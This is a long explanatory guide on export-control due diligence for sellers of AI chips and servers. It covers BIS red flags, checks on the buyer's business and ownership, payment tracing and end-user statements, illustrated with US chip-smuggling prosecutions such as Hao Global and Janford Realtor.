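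Share capital is also easy to misread. It is the money shareholders have put in, which the company may have spent years ago. In Singapore, a company can start with one dollar of share capital. A buyer with little share capital may still be able to fund a large purchase by borrowing from a parent or a bank, but it should then be able to produce the loan agreement.

BIS recommends asking new customers for a copy of their business licence. As the table shows, a Singapore company may not have a document called a business licence, and a seller that treats its absence as evasion will offend honest customers. A Malaysian premises licence is more informative than a Hong Kong certificate because the council grants it for a particular activity at a particular address. If the licence covers storage but the customer says it runs a data centre there, either the licence or the customer's statement is wrong.

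Accounts would help most, but the registers often lack them for the small private companies that a smuggler is likely to use. Singapore and Malaysia broadly exempt solvent companies from filing accounts on the register if they have no more than twenty shareholders, none of them another company. The seller therefore has to ask the buyer for its accounts and for the name of the auditor or accountant who can confirm them. Hong Kong companies generally need an annual audit but do not publish the result, so one that has traded for several years should have audited accounts available.

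One American case suggests how much a buyer's balance sheet can reveal. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors accused Hsu of buying the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The US attorney called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Others funded the purchases, so a supplier that checked only whether the payments cleared would have noticed nothing wrong. Had the supplier asked for accounts, Hsu would have had to produce a nearly empty balance sheet, forge a better one or give a reason for not providing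 one.

Staff records are among the harder things to fake. Employers in all three places must make regular payments into retirement schemes for most local employees, so a buyer that says it has thirty staff can show a year of these payments with the names blacked out. A front company would have had to spend money every month to create the same record. The seller should also ask to speak to the engineer who will run the servers. Half an hour of questions about networking, storage and job-scheduling software is usually enough to tell whether the buyer has a technical team.

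### Purchase history and online presence

Two of BIS's 2025 red flags concern the customer's purchase history. Flag 1 applies if the customer never received exports of these chips or servers before October 2022, when the controls began. Flag 2 applies if the customer received them before then but its purchases rose significantly afterwards. Related advice is to check whether the company was incorporated after October 2022.

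The reasoning is sound, because Chinese buyers who lost their direct supply in October 2022 needed new companies to buy for them, or old ones willing to buy more. But the AI boom began within weeks of the controls. Together, the two flags cover every customer that has entered the market since 2022 and every earlier customer that has grown much, which must be most of the industry. A seller can't treat either flag as strong evidence, but it can use them to choose which customers to question, and it should record why the answers satisfied it.

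The rest of the purchase history is more informative than the date. A computing company usually buys ordinary servers, storage and network switches before or alongside AI servers. If a company's first recorded hardware purchase is 64 H100 servers, it should have a very good explanation. The seller knows only its own sales, so it has to ask the buyer for invoices from other suppliers and confirm a few of them.

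The seller can also check an existing customer's support record. Large servers break down, so a company that has run forty of them for a year will probably have asked for parts or help. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) quotes an NVIDIA spokesman as saying that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products, so a smuggler has reason not to report faults. If a customer has never reported a fault and now wants sixty more servers, the seller should find out where the first forty are.

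Flag 4 covers companies with "little to no presence online" and companies whose English website differs in worrying ways from its version in another language. It applies to the company receiving the shipment as well as to the customer. Someone who reads both languages has to compare the two versions. For example, the English page might describe a Singapore cloud provider while the Chinese page gives a head office in Shenzhen, which would bring the sale under the headquarters rule.

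A poor website is a stronger warning sign for a cloud company than for a freight forwarder. Plenty of honest forwarders get their work through personal contacts and have a single web page with a telephone number. A cloud company has to attract customers and let them log in, so it should have prices, technical documents and a working service. The seller can check the service by opening an account and trying to rent a machine. It can also look for the company's internet addresses in the public database of APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, although a small provider may use its data centre's addresses.

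The date the company registered its web address and older copies of its website in an internet archive are useful evidence because the company cannot easily backdate them. A good current website proves very little, since anyone can now generate one in an afternoon. BIS also suggests checking whether the customer's telephone number belongs to the country where the customer says it is. Customer references are useful if the seller finds the referee's number independently, since a number supplied by the buyer may belong to a friend of the buyer.

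### A forwarder asks for 64 servers

Suppose a Singapore freight forwarder asks a server maker for 64 servers, each with eight H100 chips. It says it will use them itself for "AI logistics" and wants them delivered to its warehouse. The company is twelve years old and has twenty staff, a simple website and no record of buying AI hardware. It is a genuine business with an excellent reputation among its customers, most of whom export machine parts.

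The Earthmade purchase order reported by the Los Angeles Times was about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or roughly $281,000 each. NVIDIA's own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and is eight rack units tall, according to its specification. Other makers' versions differ somewhat.

| | One server | The whole order |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 8 | 512 |
| Price | About $281,000 | About $18 million |
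| Maximum power | 10.2 kW | About 653 kW |
| Height in a rack | 8 units | 512 units |
| Weight in packaging | About 170 kg | About 10.9 tonnes |

At four servers to a rack, the order fills 16 racks, each drawing about 41 kilowatts. The switches and storage need additional space and power. Many older data centres cannot power or cool racks that draw this much. Their operators would have to spread the servers out, perhaps one to a rack, which would take 64 racks.

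Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. A common household air conditioner removes about 3.5 kilowatts, so the servers alone would need the cooling capacity of more than 180 of them. If cooling and electrical losses add 40 per cent to the load, as is plausible in a warm climate, the site needs about 914 kilowatts. A year of electricity at that load would cost about $1.6 million, assuming 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

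The forwarder's warehouse covers 1,200 square metres, so it has plenty of room for the servers. Lighting at ten watts per square metre takes 12 kilowatts. Even with office air conditioning, computers and forklift chargers, 100 kilowatts would be a generous estimate of what the building now uses. The servers need about nine times that. A buyer that meant to run them there would already have letters and quotations from the electricity company for a larger connection and from engineers for cooling.

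The forwarder's finances don't fit the order either. A forwarder's revenue overstates its size, because most of the money goes straight to airlines, shipping lines and lorry firms. Suppose the forwarder takes in $8 million a year and passes on three-quarters of it. That leaves $2 million for wages, rent and everything else, of which perhaps $300,000 is profit. The servers would cost sixty years of profit, and their electricity alone would use up four-fifths of the $2 million.

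These business figures are assumptions, and the seller should replace them with figures from the buyer's accounts. The server price is also uncertain, because it comes from an alleged scheme that ran mainly in 2023 and 2024, and the H100 is now an old chip. Even at half that price, the order would cost more than the forwarder's annual revenue.

The forwarder also has to explain why it needs 512 chips, since a company with twenty staff could rent a few hours of computing time instead. If it wants to train its own large model, someone there should be able to describe the data, the software and the reason for training it.

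So the stated use is not credible, and the servers are almost certainly for someone else. The forwarder may be buying for a respectable customer who wants one company to handle purchase and delivery, and may have written "own use" because it seemed simplest.

An alert based only on size could miss this order. BIS advises extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers, and 64 H100 servers use about a fifteenth of that.

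### The same order from a more suitable buyer

If the forwarder replies that it is a reseller, the objections about power and cooling no longer apply, because a reseller doesn't run the servers. It should instead show that it trades in computers, with supplier agreements, past invoices for similar equipment, technical sales staff and a purchase order from its own customer. A reseller with modest capital can handle an $18 million order if its customer pays in advance or a bank finances the sale, so weak accounts matter less than they did for the forwarder. BIS suggests that the customer, in this case the reseller, declare the next buyer's name and address. The seller then has to test that company in the same way, starting with its power supply and accounts.

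Reselling is the easiest role for a front company to claim because it needs few staff, no special premises and no long-term use for the goods, and the company can pass off a refusal to name customers as ordinary commercial caution. If a forwarder first says the servers are for its own use, then says they are for resale after the seller asks about electricity, the seller should keep a record of both answers.

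An honest start-up cloud company may be eight months old, with six employees, no previous purchases and no accounts worth reading, so it fails nearly every test based on history. It should instead be able to prove its plans with evidence such as signed investment or loan agreements, a data-centre contract for at least 650 kilowatts of server power, orders for switches and storage, and engineers who have run large clusters elsewhere. It may also have signed letters of intent from prospective customers. The file should also include the data centre's own written attestation.

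The start-up should also have a financial model that a sceptical seller can check. The 512 chips provide about 4.5 million chip-hours a year. If the company expects to rent out 60 per cent of them at $2 an hour, it would take in about $5.4 million a year. After $1.6 million for electricity, it would need nearly five years to earn back the price of the servers, before wages, rent and interest. That would be a poor investment in ageing chips, so the founders should be able to explain why they expect to do better, such as a lower purchase price or a customer who has committed to more hours. Founders who have never done this calculation either are not serious or do not expect to make their money by renting out computing power.

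A buyer's ability to pay does not show that the order fits its business. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips. Tommy Shad English, who said he represented a company in Thailand, allegedly signed certifications that the servers were not for China. By January 2024 he had paid more than $20 million, which exceeds the price of the 64-server order. The chip maker could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through. A second order three months later, for 500 servers through another Thai company, did not go through either.

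The sellers turned away two very large orders about two years before the FBI made its first arrest in the case, in March 2026. English and two other men are charged with conspiring to commit smuggling and export-control violations, which remain allegations. According to the authorities, the men texted each other about "fake" corporate niceties that would help the purchases along. Such niceties may get a buyer past a quick look at its website, but they don't give it a working business in Thailand that wants 750 servers.

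A large logistics group building its own computing service is the hardest of these buyers to judge fairly, because its name will raise flag 6 even though it may be genuine. An $18 million order is less than half of one per cent of annual revenue for a group with revenue of $5 billion. The group's published accounts will show whether it can pay, but the seller also needs to know why it wants the servers. The seller should ask for the board paper or budget that approved the project, the name of the executive in charge, and bills from the cloud companies whose machines the group has been renting. A group that has outgrown rented computing will have such bills, probably rising month by month. The delivery address and the department placing the order matter here as they do for a bank.

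The seller also has to make sure that it is dealing with the group itself. Anyone can register a company with a similar name or send emails from an address one letter away from the real one. The seller can check in ten minutes by calling the head office on the number in the group's annual report. A new subsidiary set up for the project will have as thin a record as any start-up, so the parent should confirm in writing that it owns and funds the subsidiary. Company registers can help confirm ownership, though searching them has its own difficulties.

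### Janford Realtor

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export NVIDIA chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says the defendants used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, as a front to buy the chips. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled the company. Despite its name, it never took part in a real-estate transaction, according to the indictment.

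Prosecutors describe four exports or attempted exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved fifty H200 chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips. Maruccia counts the H200s among the goods that reached China, but the Justice Department says their export was never completed. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and never applied for an export licence.

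A seller could have seen the mismatch without any special skill. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes the US attorney, Greg Kehoe, who called the company "a round peg in a square hole" and asked why a Tampa realty firm was sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand. An estate agency might buy one good graphics card to make virtual house tours, but it has no use for hundreds of data-centre chips.

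A little checking would also have discredited Janford's claim to be an estate agency. FOX 13 reports that the company used a phony address in a Tampa office building, which a visit or a call to the building's manager might have exposed. Florida requires real-estate brokers to hold a licence and lets the public search for licence holders online. A seller could have asked Janford for its licence number and the name of someone whose house it had sold.

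In May 2025, the month BIS issued its red flags for AI chips, Ho allegedly tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". FOX 13 does not give a reason, but the new name could have made later orders look less strange. It would not have changed what the company had done, so a seller should look up a buyer's earlier names as well as its current one.

However, the supplier that prosecutors have identified was allegedly part of the scheme. Brian Raymond, another of the four defendants, ran an electronics company in Alabama, and the indictment accuses him of supplying chips to Ho and others for illegal export. According to Maruccia, prosecutors say Raymond received $2 million from Janford. If the allegation is true, a better test of Janford's business would not have helped at this point in the chain, because Raymond would have been the one applying it and he already knew where the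 chips were going.

Raymond's company, an electronics firm buying electronics, would have easily passed the business-fit test with whoever sold it the chips. That seller would have learned of the estate agency only by asking for the next customer's name. However, Raymond was not the only source. Maruccia refers to payments to other sellers, and Fortune (2025) reports that the defendants also placed orders through a second, unnamed US company. Any honest seller that dealt directly with Janford could have spotted the mismatch from the name on the order, although a sale between two American companies may have seemed routine.

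Weeks after the indictment, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell some advanced chips to approved customers in China. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* reports that the prosecution would continue. Kehoe said the approved sales were different because they disclosed who would receive the chips.

The outcome of the case is uncertain. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described Janford's role as an allegation by prosecutors. The article mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not link any of them to the Tampa defendants.

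## Finding out who controls and pays the buyer

A company with its own data centre, trained engineers and healthy accounts can still be buying for somebody else. A Chinese group may own the company, or a Chinese customer may have paid for the servers in advance. Either fact can determine whether the sale needs a licence, but a seller won't discover it by checking whether the order matches the buyer's electricity supply.

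### The headquarters test

The headquarters requirement of November 2023 also covers a buyer outside China if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 destination. If a data-centre operator in Johor belongs to a Singapore holding company owned by a group headquartered in Shenzhen, the Shenzhen group is the ultimate parent. A delivery to Johor then needs a licence, just as a delivery to Shenzhen would.

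BIS has moved this requirement within the regulations, which confused exporters. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved most of it from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6 in January 2025. An exporter could easily have concluded that the requirement lapsed when BIS decided not to enforce that rule.

BIS corrected that impression in its guidance of 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), exporters must identify a customer's parent and its headquarters before shipping, and can't rely on a delivery address in Singapore or Malaysia. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the machines they already had, until further notice. It also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig takes as a hint that they should review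 past sales.

In November 2026 BIS interpreted the requirement more broadly than many exporters had. The regulation covers shipments "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Under BIS's interpretation, the phrase covers shipments that such a company buys, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight reports that it also covers shipments to a data centre when such a company remotely uses more than half of the centre's computing capacity.

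So truthful shipping papers may not be enough. If a Chinese company pays a Singapore reseller for forty servers, and a Japanese company installs and keeps them in Osaka, the consignee and end user on the papers are correct. The sale still needs a licence under BIS's reading, because the Chinese company is an indirect purchaser.

The remote-use part can apply to small sites. The order for 64 servers in the last section had 512 H100 chips, with a total processing performance of roughly 8.2 million, below the 12 million at which BIS's new data-centre control begins. But if those are the only machines on the site and a Shenzhen company rents 40 of them, it has 62.5 per cent of the capacity, and the headquarters requirement applies. If it rented 30, it would have 47 per cent and the requirement would not apply, so a data centre has a reason to understate how much it rents out.

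Holland & Knight calls this reading expansive and puts BIS's "clarification" in quotation marks. BIS gave the reading in the preamble to the rule, so a company accused over an older sale could argue that the regulation itself did not include it. BIS has told companies that took the narrower view to disclose any violations. A seller would be unwise to rely on the argument for a new sale.

### Tracing the owners

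The seller should begin with the date of incorporation, which is on the company extract it has already bought. A date before the October 2022 controls proves little, because anyone can buy an older company, so the seller should also find out when the current shareholders and directors joined. If they all joined a 2015 company in the same week of 2023, its first eight years are little evidence of who runs it now.

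The seller then checks the buyer's shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the seller buys that company's extract too, and continues up the chain until it reaches individuals, a government or a group with published accounts. The chain often passes through a place such as the British Virgin Islands, where the public can't normally look up shareholders. Singapore and Hong Kong require companies to record who really controls them, but don't open those records to the public either. Where public records don't show the owners, the seller has to ask the buyer for a certified share register and an ownership chart signed by a director. The chart is only the buyer's own account of who owns it, but a false chart is useful evidence later.

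A seller may end its search too early when a shareholder has a common name. Very many people are named Wang Lei, so if that name appears on a share register, the seller needs a date of birth or a passport copy to tell whether this is the Wang Lei who runs a company in Shenzhen.

The headquarters comes third because the seller has to locate it for both the buyer and the ultimate parent. The registered office is weaker evidence than facts such as where the chief executive and finance director work, where the company advertises its senior jobs, and which office negotiates the contract. If the buyer's staff in Singapore need approval from Shenzhen to agree a price, the seller should ask who gives it.

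A shareholder's nationality doesn't determine where a company is headquartered. If a Chinese citizen lives in Singapore and runs a company from there, that doesn't make the company headquartered in China. A seller that refuses every such customer will lose honest business without complying any better with the rule. The data-centre control requires a broader inquiry, which covers owners and controllers located in China as well as companies headquartered there.

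The seller should then look up the directors. Singapore and Malaysia both require at least one director who lives in the country, and corporate service firms supply people to fill the post. A local director who sits on two hundred other boards was probably supplied this way. This is legal and common among foreign-owned companies, but it means the local director's name doesn't show who controls the company. The other directors matter more, especially if they also hold posts at a Chinese company. A short call with the person who signed the order will often show whether they can make decisions.

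Addresses can connect companies that have no shareholder in common. The seller should check who else uses the buyer's registered address, office and delivery site. A match means little at a service firm's address, which hundreds of companies may share. It means a good deal more if the buyer shares a private office with one small company, particularly one the seller previously turned away as a customer. In 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List as separate entries because shell companies used them, so the seller should screen the buyer's address as well as its name.

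Web-domain records show when a website's address was registered and sometimes who registered it. Most registrars now hide the owner's details, but commercial services keep older records, which may list an email address at a different company. The seller can also check whether the two companies' websites share a telephone number, a mail server or whole paragraphs of text. Shared text is weaker evidence of a connection than an email address at the other company, because a web designer may reuse text for unrelated clients.

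The seller should search the US government's Consolidated Screening List only after these checks, because they give it more names to search: the buyer, its former names, its parents, its directors and the companies at its address. It should search the Chinese names as well as the English ones. If a name matches, the seller should hold the sale until it has resolved the match. Finding no match proves only that none of these names is on the list.

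Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* describes what can happen when a company relies too much on a clean screening result. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio firm, sold about $265,000 of machine parts to a Russian customer. It screened the customer periodically and apparently found no match, but the parts still needed licences. In August 2026 the firm agreed to pay $1 million to settle BIS's allegations.

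### Following the money

In the same case, Container Manufacturing's bank declined in December 2024 to process transfers connected with the Russian customer. BIS considered this a red flag that the company should have resolved before exporting anything more. The company consulted its bank and outside lawyers but did not suspend the trade, and the next month it asked whether the customer would reissue its orders in a partner's name. Mondaq reports that a company executive and the controller were copied on the request, so it would be very hard to explain as a clerk's mistake.

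A seller of AI servers normally sees the name, bank and country of the account that pays it. It should insist on payment from an account in the buyer's own name and hold the order if somebody else pays. This test is weak by itself because the buyer can collect the money from China first and then pay from its own account, as ALX Solutions allegedly did.

The seller also needs to know how the buyer got the money. The accounts, loan agreement or customer's order that the seller collected when checking the buyer's business may already explain this. If they don't, the seller should ask for bank statements covering the weeks before payment and look for an incoming transfer of a similar amount. Statements are easy to forge, so it is better if the buyer's bank sends them directly to the seller.

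If a Singapore company supplied the money, the seller has to trace that company too. A payer who wants to hide can add accounts faster than a seller can check them, so money from Malaysia or Singapore is only mildly reassuring, as Earthmade's alleged receipts from Malaysian shipment companies suggest. Money from China or Hong Kong is much more informative. The payer may be a lender with no interest in the servers or the indirect purchaser that BIS described in November, and the seller has to establish which.

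### When ownership and control point to different firms

The results of these checks can conflict. The register may list a Malaysian businessman as sole owner while the emails, the money and the technical staff all come from a company in Shenzhen. He may be holding the shares for that company under a private agreement, or the company may be his largest customer.

The seller should check both the owner and the apparent controller, then ask the buyer for documents that help show which of these explanations is right. A shareholders' agreement shows who can appoint and dismiss directors. A company's instructions to its bank show who can approve payments. A loan agreement may let the lender take over the shares, sometimes for a token sum. If the Shenzhen company is only a customer, there should be a contract and invoices at ordinary prices.

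The US rules treat ownership and control differently. The headquarters requirement refers to an "ultimate parent company", which fits a chain of shareholdings more easily than a secret arrangement. The data-centre control directs exporters to find out about "direct or indirect ownership or control", and Holland & Knight reads that as including control in the meaning of ultimate parent. A seller who can't rule out a Chinese controller should therefore treat that controller as the parent and, if the seller still wants the sale, name both the controller and the owner in a licence application. Treating the Malaysian owner as the parent because that makes the paperwork easier would look very much like deliberate avoidance.

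The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025, extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on certain other listed parties, to any foreign company in which they own 50 per cent or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds the stakes together, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 per cent reach the threshold. The rule counts only ownership, so a listed company that holds 40 per cent does not reach the threshold even if it appoints the whole board.

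Indirect stakes also count. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of company A, and A owns 60 per cent of company B, the rule covers both A and B. The restrictions on a covered company also apply to the companies it owns, so B is covered through A, even though the listed company's economic interest in B is only 36 per cent (60 per cent of 60 per cent).

The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it in November 2025 for a year, under a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare-earth exports. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS published an extension on 9 November that continues the suspension through 10 January 2027 and leaves the rule's text unchanged. The requirements return after that unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10,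 2027* (2026) notes that BIS has not said whether it plans any changes.

In the meantime, BIS applies its older standard. The restrictions cover the listed company and parts of it that are not legally distinct, such as a branch, but not a separate subsidiary (Arnold & Porter, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule*, 2025).

It is less clear what a seller must do during the suspension if it knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but doesn't know how much. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes red flag 29, which came in with the rule and requires the exporter to find out the percentage or apply for a licence. Crowell & Moring believes that duty continues. However, BIS's original suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspends "all changes" that the rule made to the EAR. BIS's general list still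 had twenty-nine red flags in January 2026, which fits Crowell & Moring's view. A seller of AI servers should ask for the percentage either way, because it needs the ownership figures for the headquarters test.

For most Chinese-owned buyers of AI servers, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes little difference, since the headquarters requirement applies whether or not the parent is on a list. It matters more for joint ventures. If two Chinese companies on a list own 30 and 20 per cent of a data-centre company in Japan, and a Japanese group owns the rest, the ultimate parent may well be the Japanese group. The Affiliates Rule does not cover this company today, but would in January.

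### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation, led to guilty pleas from Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global, the Houston shell company with almost no assets. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), the fullest account, draws on court documents and identifies Hao Global's supplier as Lenovo, a computer maker headquartered in Beijing and Morrisville, North Carolina.

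According to his plea agreement, Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. The first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 H100 baseboards (server boards that hold up to eight chips each) for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The next month, an international logistics company collected the goods from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

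The deposit on the second order came from another logistics company, Fortune Global of Hong Kong, which wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, with 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips. He told Lenovo the baseboards were for an AI company in Thailand. The deposit was less than 3 per cent of the price, and Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions. The first 32 baseboards were to be ready for collection in February.

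BIS agents intercepted and detained them in Atlanta. The Wire China reports that Hsu then turned to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York City. Investigators allege that Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who owned a small IT company in New York, directed the work there through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Workers opened the boxes and covered NVIDIA's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", a made-up brand. Investigators found five shipments handled this way. The goods allegedly went to Canada, probably on their way to China, with export papers that described them as adapters.

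In early May 2025, agents received information about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent two days later and secretly removed the chips soon afterwards. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May, someone connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips, provided a team could inspect them first.

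Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan organised that team. He was co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, a data-centre installation company in Virginia with a parent in Beijing. On 27 May the inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes in a BIS warehouse, under surveillance cameras, and compared the contents with photographs showing NVIDIA labels. An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. The next day the smugglers arrived with three lorries, and BIS agents detained the goods.

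The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. It also gives a separate figure of more than $50 million for the chips and cash seized in the whole operation. Its total of at least $160 million includes attempted exports, so that figure is not the value of what reached China.

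### Who was behind Fortune Global

Fortune Global would have passed a simple check of its age, because it had existed since 2020. Its sole registered owner was Wang Lei, but The Wire China found several signs that the real controller was Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen logistics company specialising in data centres.

Somebody had used a Shengda email address to set up Fortune Global's website. A Fortune Global supplier had described the company in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary, although the two had no shareholding in common. The group chat about recovering the chips allegedly included three representatives of Fortune Global and Shengda, Yuan, and two senior employees of Asiacom's parent in Beijing. One of those employees called Fortune Global a "best friend" of the parent. Shengda had been one of the parent's main suppliers as recently as 2022.

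The supplier's filing is the strongest public clue because a business partner had little reason to invent the relationship, though it could have misunderstood it. The email address might show only that Shengda's staff helped with the website. Shengda also claimed to be a certified NVIDIA partner, but The Wire China did not find it on NVIDIA's list, which a seller could have checked in a few minutes.

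A sale to Fortune Global needed a licence whoever owned the company, because it was in Hong Kong. Under BIS's 2026 reading of "for an entity", the order would have needed a licence even if the Thai company had been genuine and had kept every chip, because Fortune Global's money was paying for them. Control would have mattered if Fortune Global had been a Singapore company owned by the same Wang Lei. The seller could then have had a clean register extract that did not show the buyer's Chinese parent.

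After The Wire China emailed Shengda for comment, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site went offline. A seller should save copies of a buyer's web pages before questioning the buyer.

### What Lenovo could have seen

Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". It also said it had a rigorous compliance programme and had cooperated fully with the authorities. The Wire China found nothing in the court documents to suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

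The table separates evidence a seller could obtain from evidence that took an investigation to find. It doesn't show which checks Lenovo made, because the published accounts don't describe them in detail.

| Evidence | Could a seller in Lenovo's position have found it? |
|---|---|
| Hao Global had almost no assets | Yes, by asking for accounts, unless Hsu forged them |
| The US and Thai end users were false | Probably, by contacting each company through details it had found independently |
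| The second order was five times the size of the first, with an end user in a different country | Yes, from its own records |
| Fortune Global supplied the deposit | Perhaps, from bank statements for January 2025 |
| Fortune Global had links to Shengda | Partly, from public records, but only once it knew Fortune Global's name |
| Chinese companies paid through intermediaries in several countries | No, beyond whatever names appeared on Hao Global's statements |
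| Workers relabelled the goods and others falsified the export papers | No, because this happened after collection |
| Yuan and others discussed recovering the chips | No, the messages were private |

The order for 300 bare baseboards was another clue. Lenovo makes complete servers, so it could have asked why a company in Houston wanted only the baseboards, and who would build them into servers for the customer in Thailand. A legitimate buyer could have pointed to a contract with another server maker, for example, but a shell company would have had to make up an answer.

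The bank statement was probably the best chance of finding the Chinese money. Fortune Global's transfer and Hao Global's deposit were for the same amount, two days apart. A genuine statement would have shown Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, paying for chips that were supposedly going to an AI company in Thailand. Fortune Global does not appear to have been named to Lenovo as consignee or end user, so BIS's red flag about logistics companies would not have applied even if it had existed in January 2025.

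Lenovo's description of a domestic sale fits the delivery, since the buyer's carriers collected the goods in North Carolina. It fits the second order less well. If Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in Thailand, Lenovo knew the chips would be exported, and whether that export needed a licence depended partly on who owned the Thai company. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises sellers of AI chips to identify the end user even when the buyer is American. Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. How much checking a seller is obliged to do is still disputed.

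Better checks at Lenovo would not have stopped the whole trade, because in two cases pallets bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a different vendor, in Massachusetts. Grunewald says the investigation got its information from a person who came forward without a reward.

### The state of the cases

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026 and left Hsu on bond until then. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas and updated on 28 January, still gives that date. The Wire China's article of 1 March mentions Hsu's plea but no sentence, and the outcome remains unconfirmed.

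Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department says he agreed to tell the inspectors not to say the goods were going to China and discussed a false story to get detained equipment released. Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States, which carries up to ten years. Both were in custody in December 2025, and in March 2026 they were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

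An EconoTimes article of 1 December 2026 still described the relabelling as an allegation by prosecutors, which suggests that no jury had convicted Gong by then, though the article does not give the status of either man's case. The Justice Department's December 2025 announcement included no charges against Fortune Global, Shengda or Asiacom.

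## Obtaining end-user statements and checking them

A seller who has traced a buyer's owners and money still depends on the buyer to say who will run the servers. Sellers usually get this information from an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. Customers can lie, as Alan Hao Hsu did when he told Lenovo's compliance team that his first chips were for an American user, according to The Wire China. But even a false statement gives the seller something to check if it includes names and addresses.

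### What the statement should contain

In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the information it thinks sellers should collect. The list is advisory, and BIS tells companies with their own forms to consider adding any of its suggestions. The table shows what each item can reveal when the seller's contact is a logistics firm.

| Item | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
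| The customer's role: purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user | A forwarder that chooses "intermediate consignee" has confirmed that the servers are for somebody else. One that chooses "end user" has to explain what it will do with them. |
| Name and address of the end user, if it is not the customer | The company missing from the order, or the forwarder's unwillingness to name it |
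| Delivery and installation addresses | A warehouse given for both, so that the seller still doesn't know where the servers will run |
| Headquarters of the customer and the end user, or of their ultimate parents | A Chinese parent behind the user, even if the forwarder itself is local |
| Intended activity: own use, stock, resale, renting out computing power or something else | A change of story, if the forwarder gave a different answer earlier |
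| Name and address of the next customer, if the goods are for resale | Another forwarder or trading company further along the chain |
| List of the goods and their export classifications | A statement copied from a smaller or less sensitive order |
| Promise to follow the EAR and pass the requirements on to later buyers | Whether the forwarder is willing to tell its client about the US rules |
| Name, title, phone number, email address, date and signature | A forwarder's employee signing for the user, or a signatory unknown at the user's office |

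BIS has the customer sign the statement. If the customer is a forwarder, it can only give its own account of another company's plans. If that account is false, the forwarder can blame its client, perhaps truthfully. The seller should therefore get one statement from the forwarder about its own role and another from the end user about the site and the use. BIS's list doesn't include the end user's statement, but without it the seller has no promise from the company that will run the servers.

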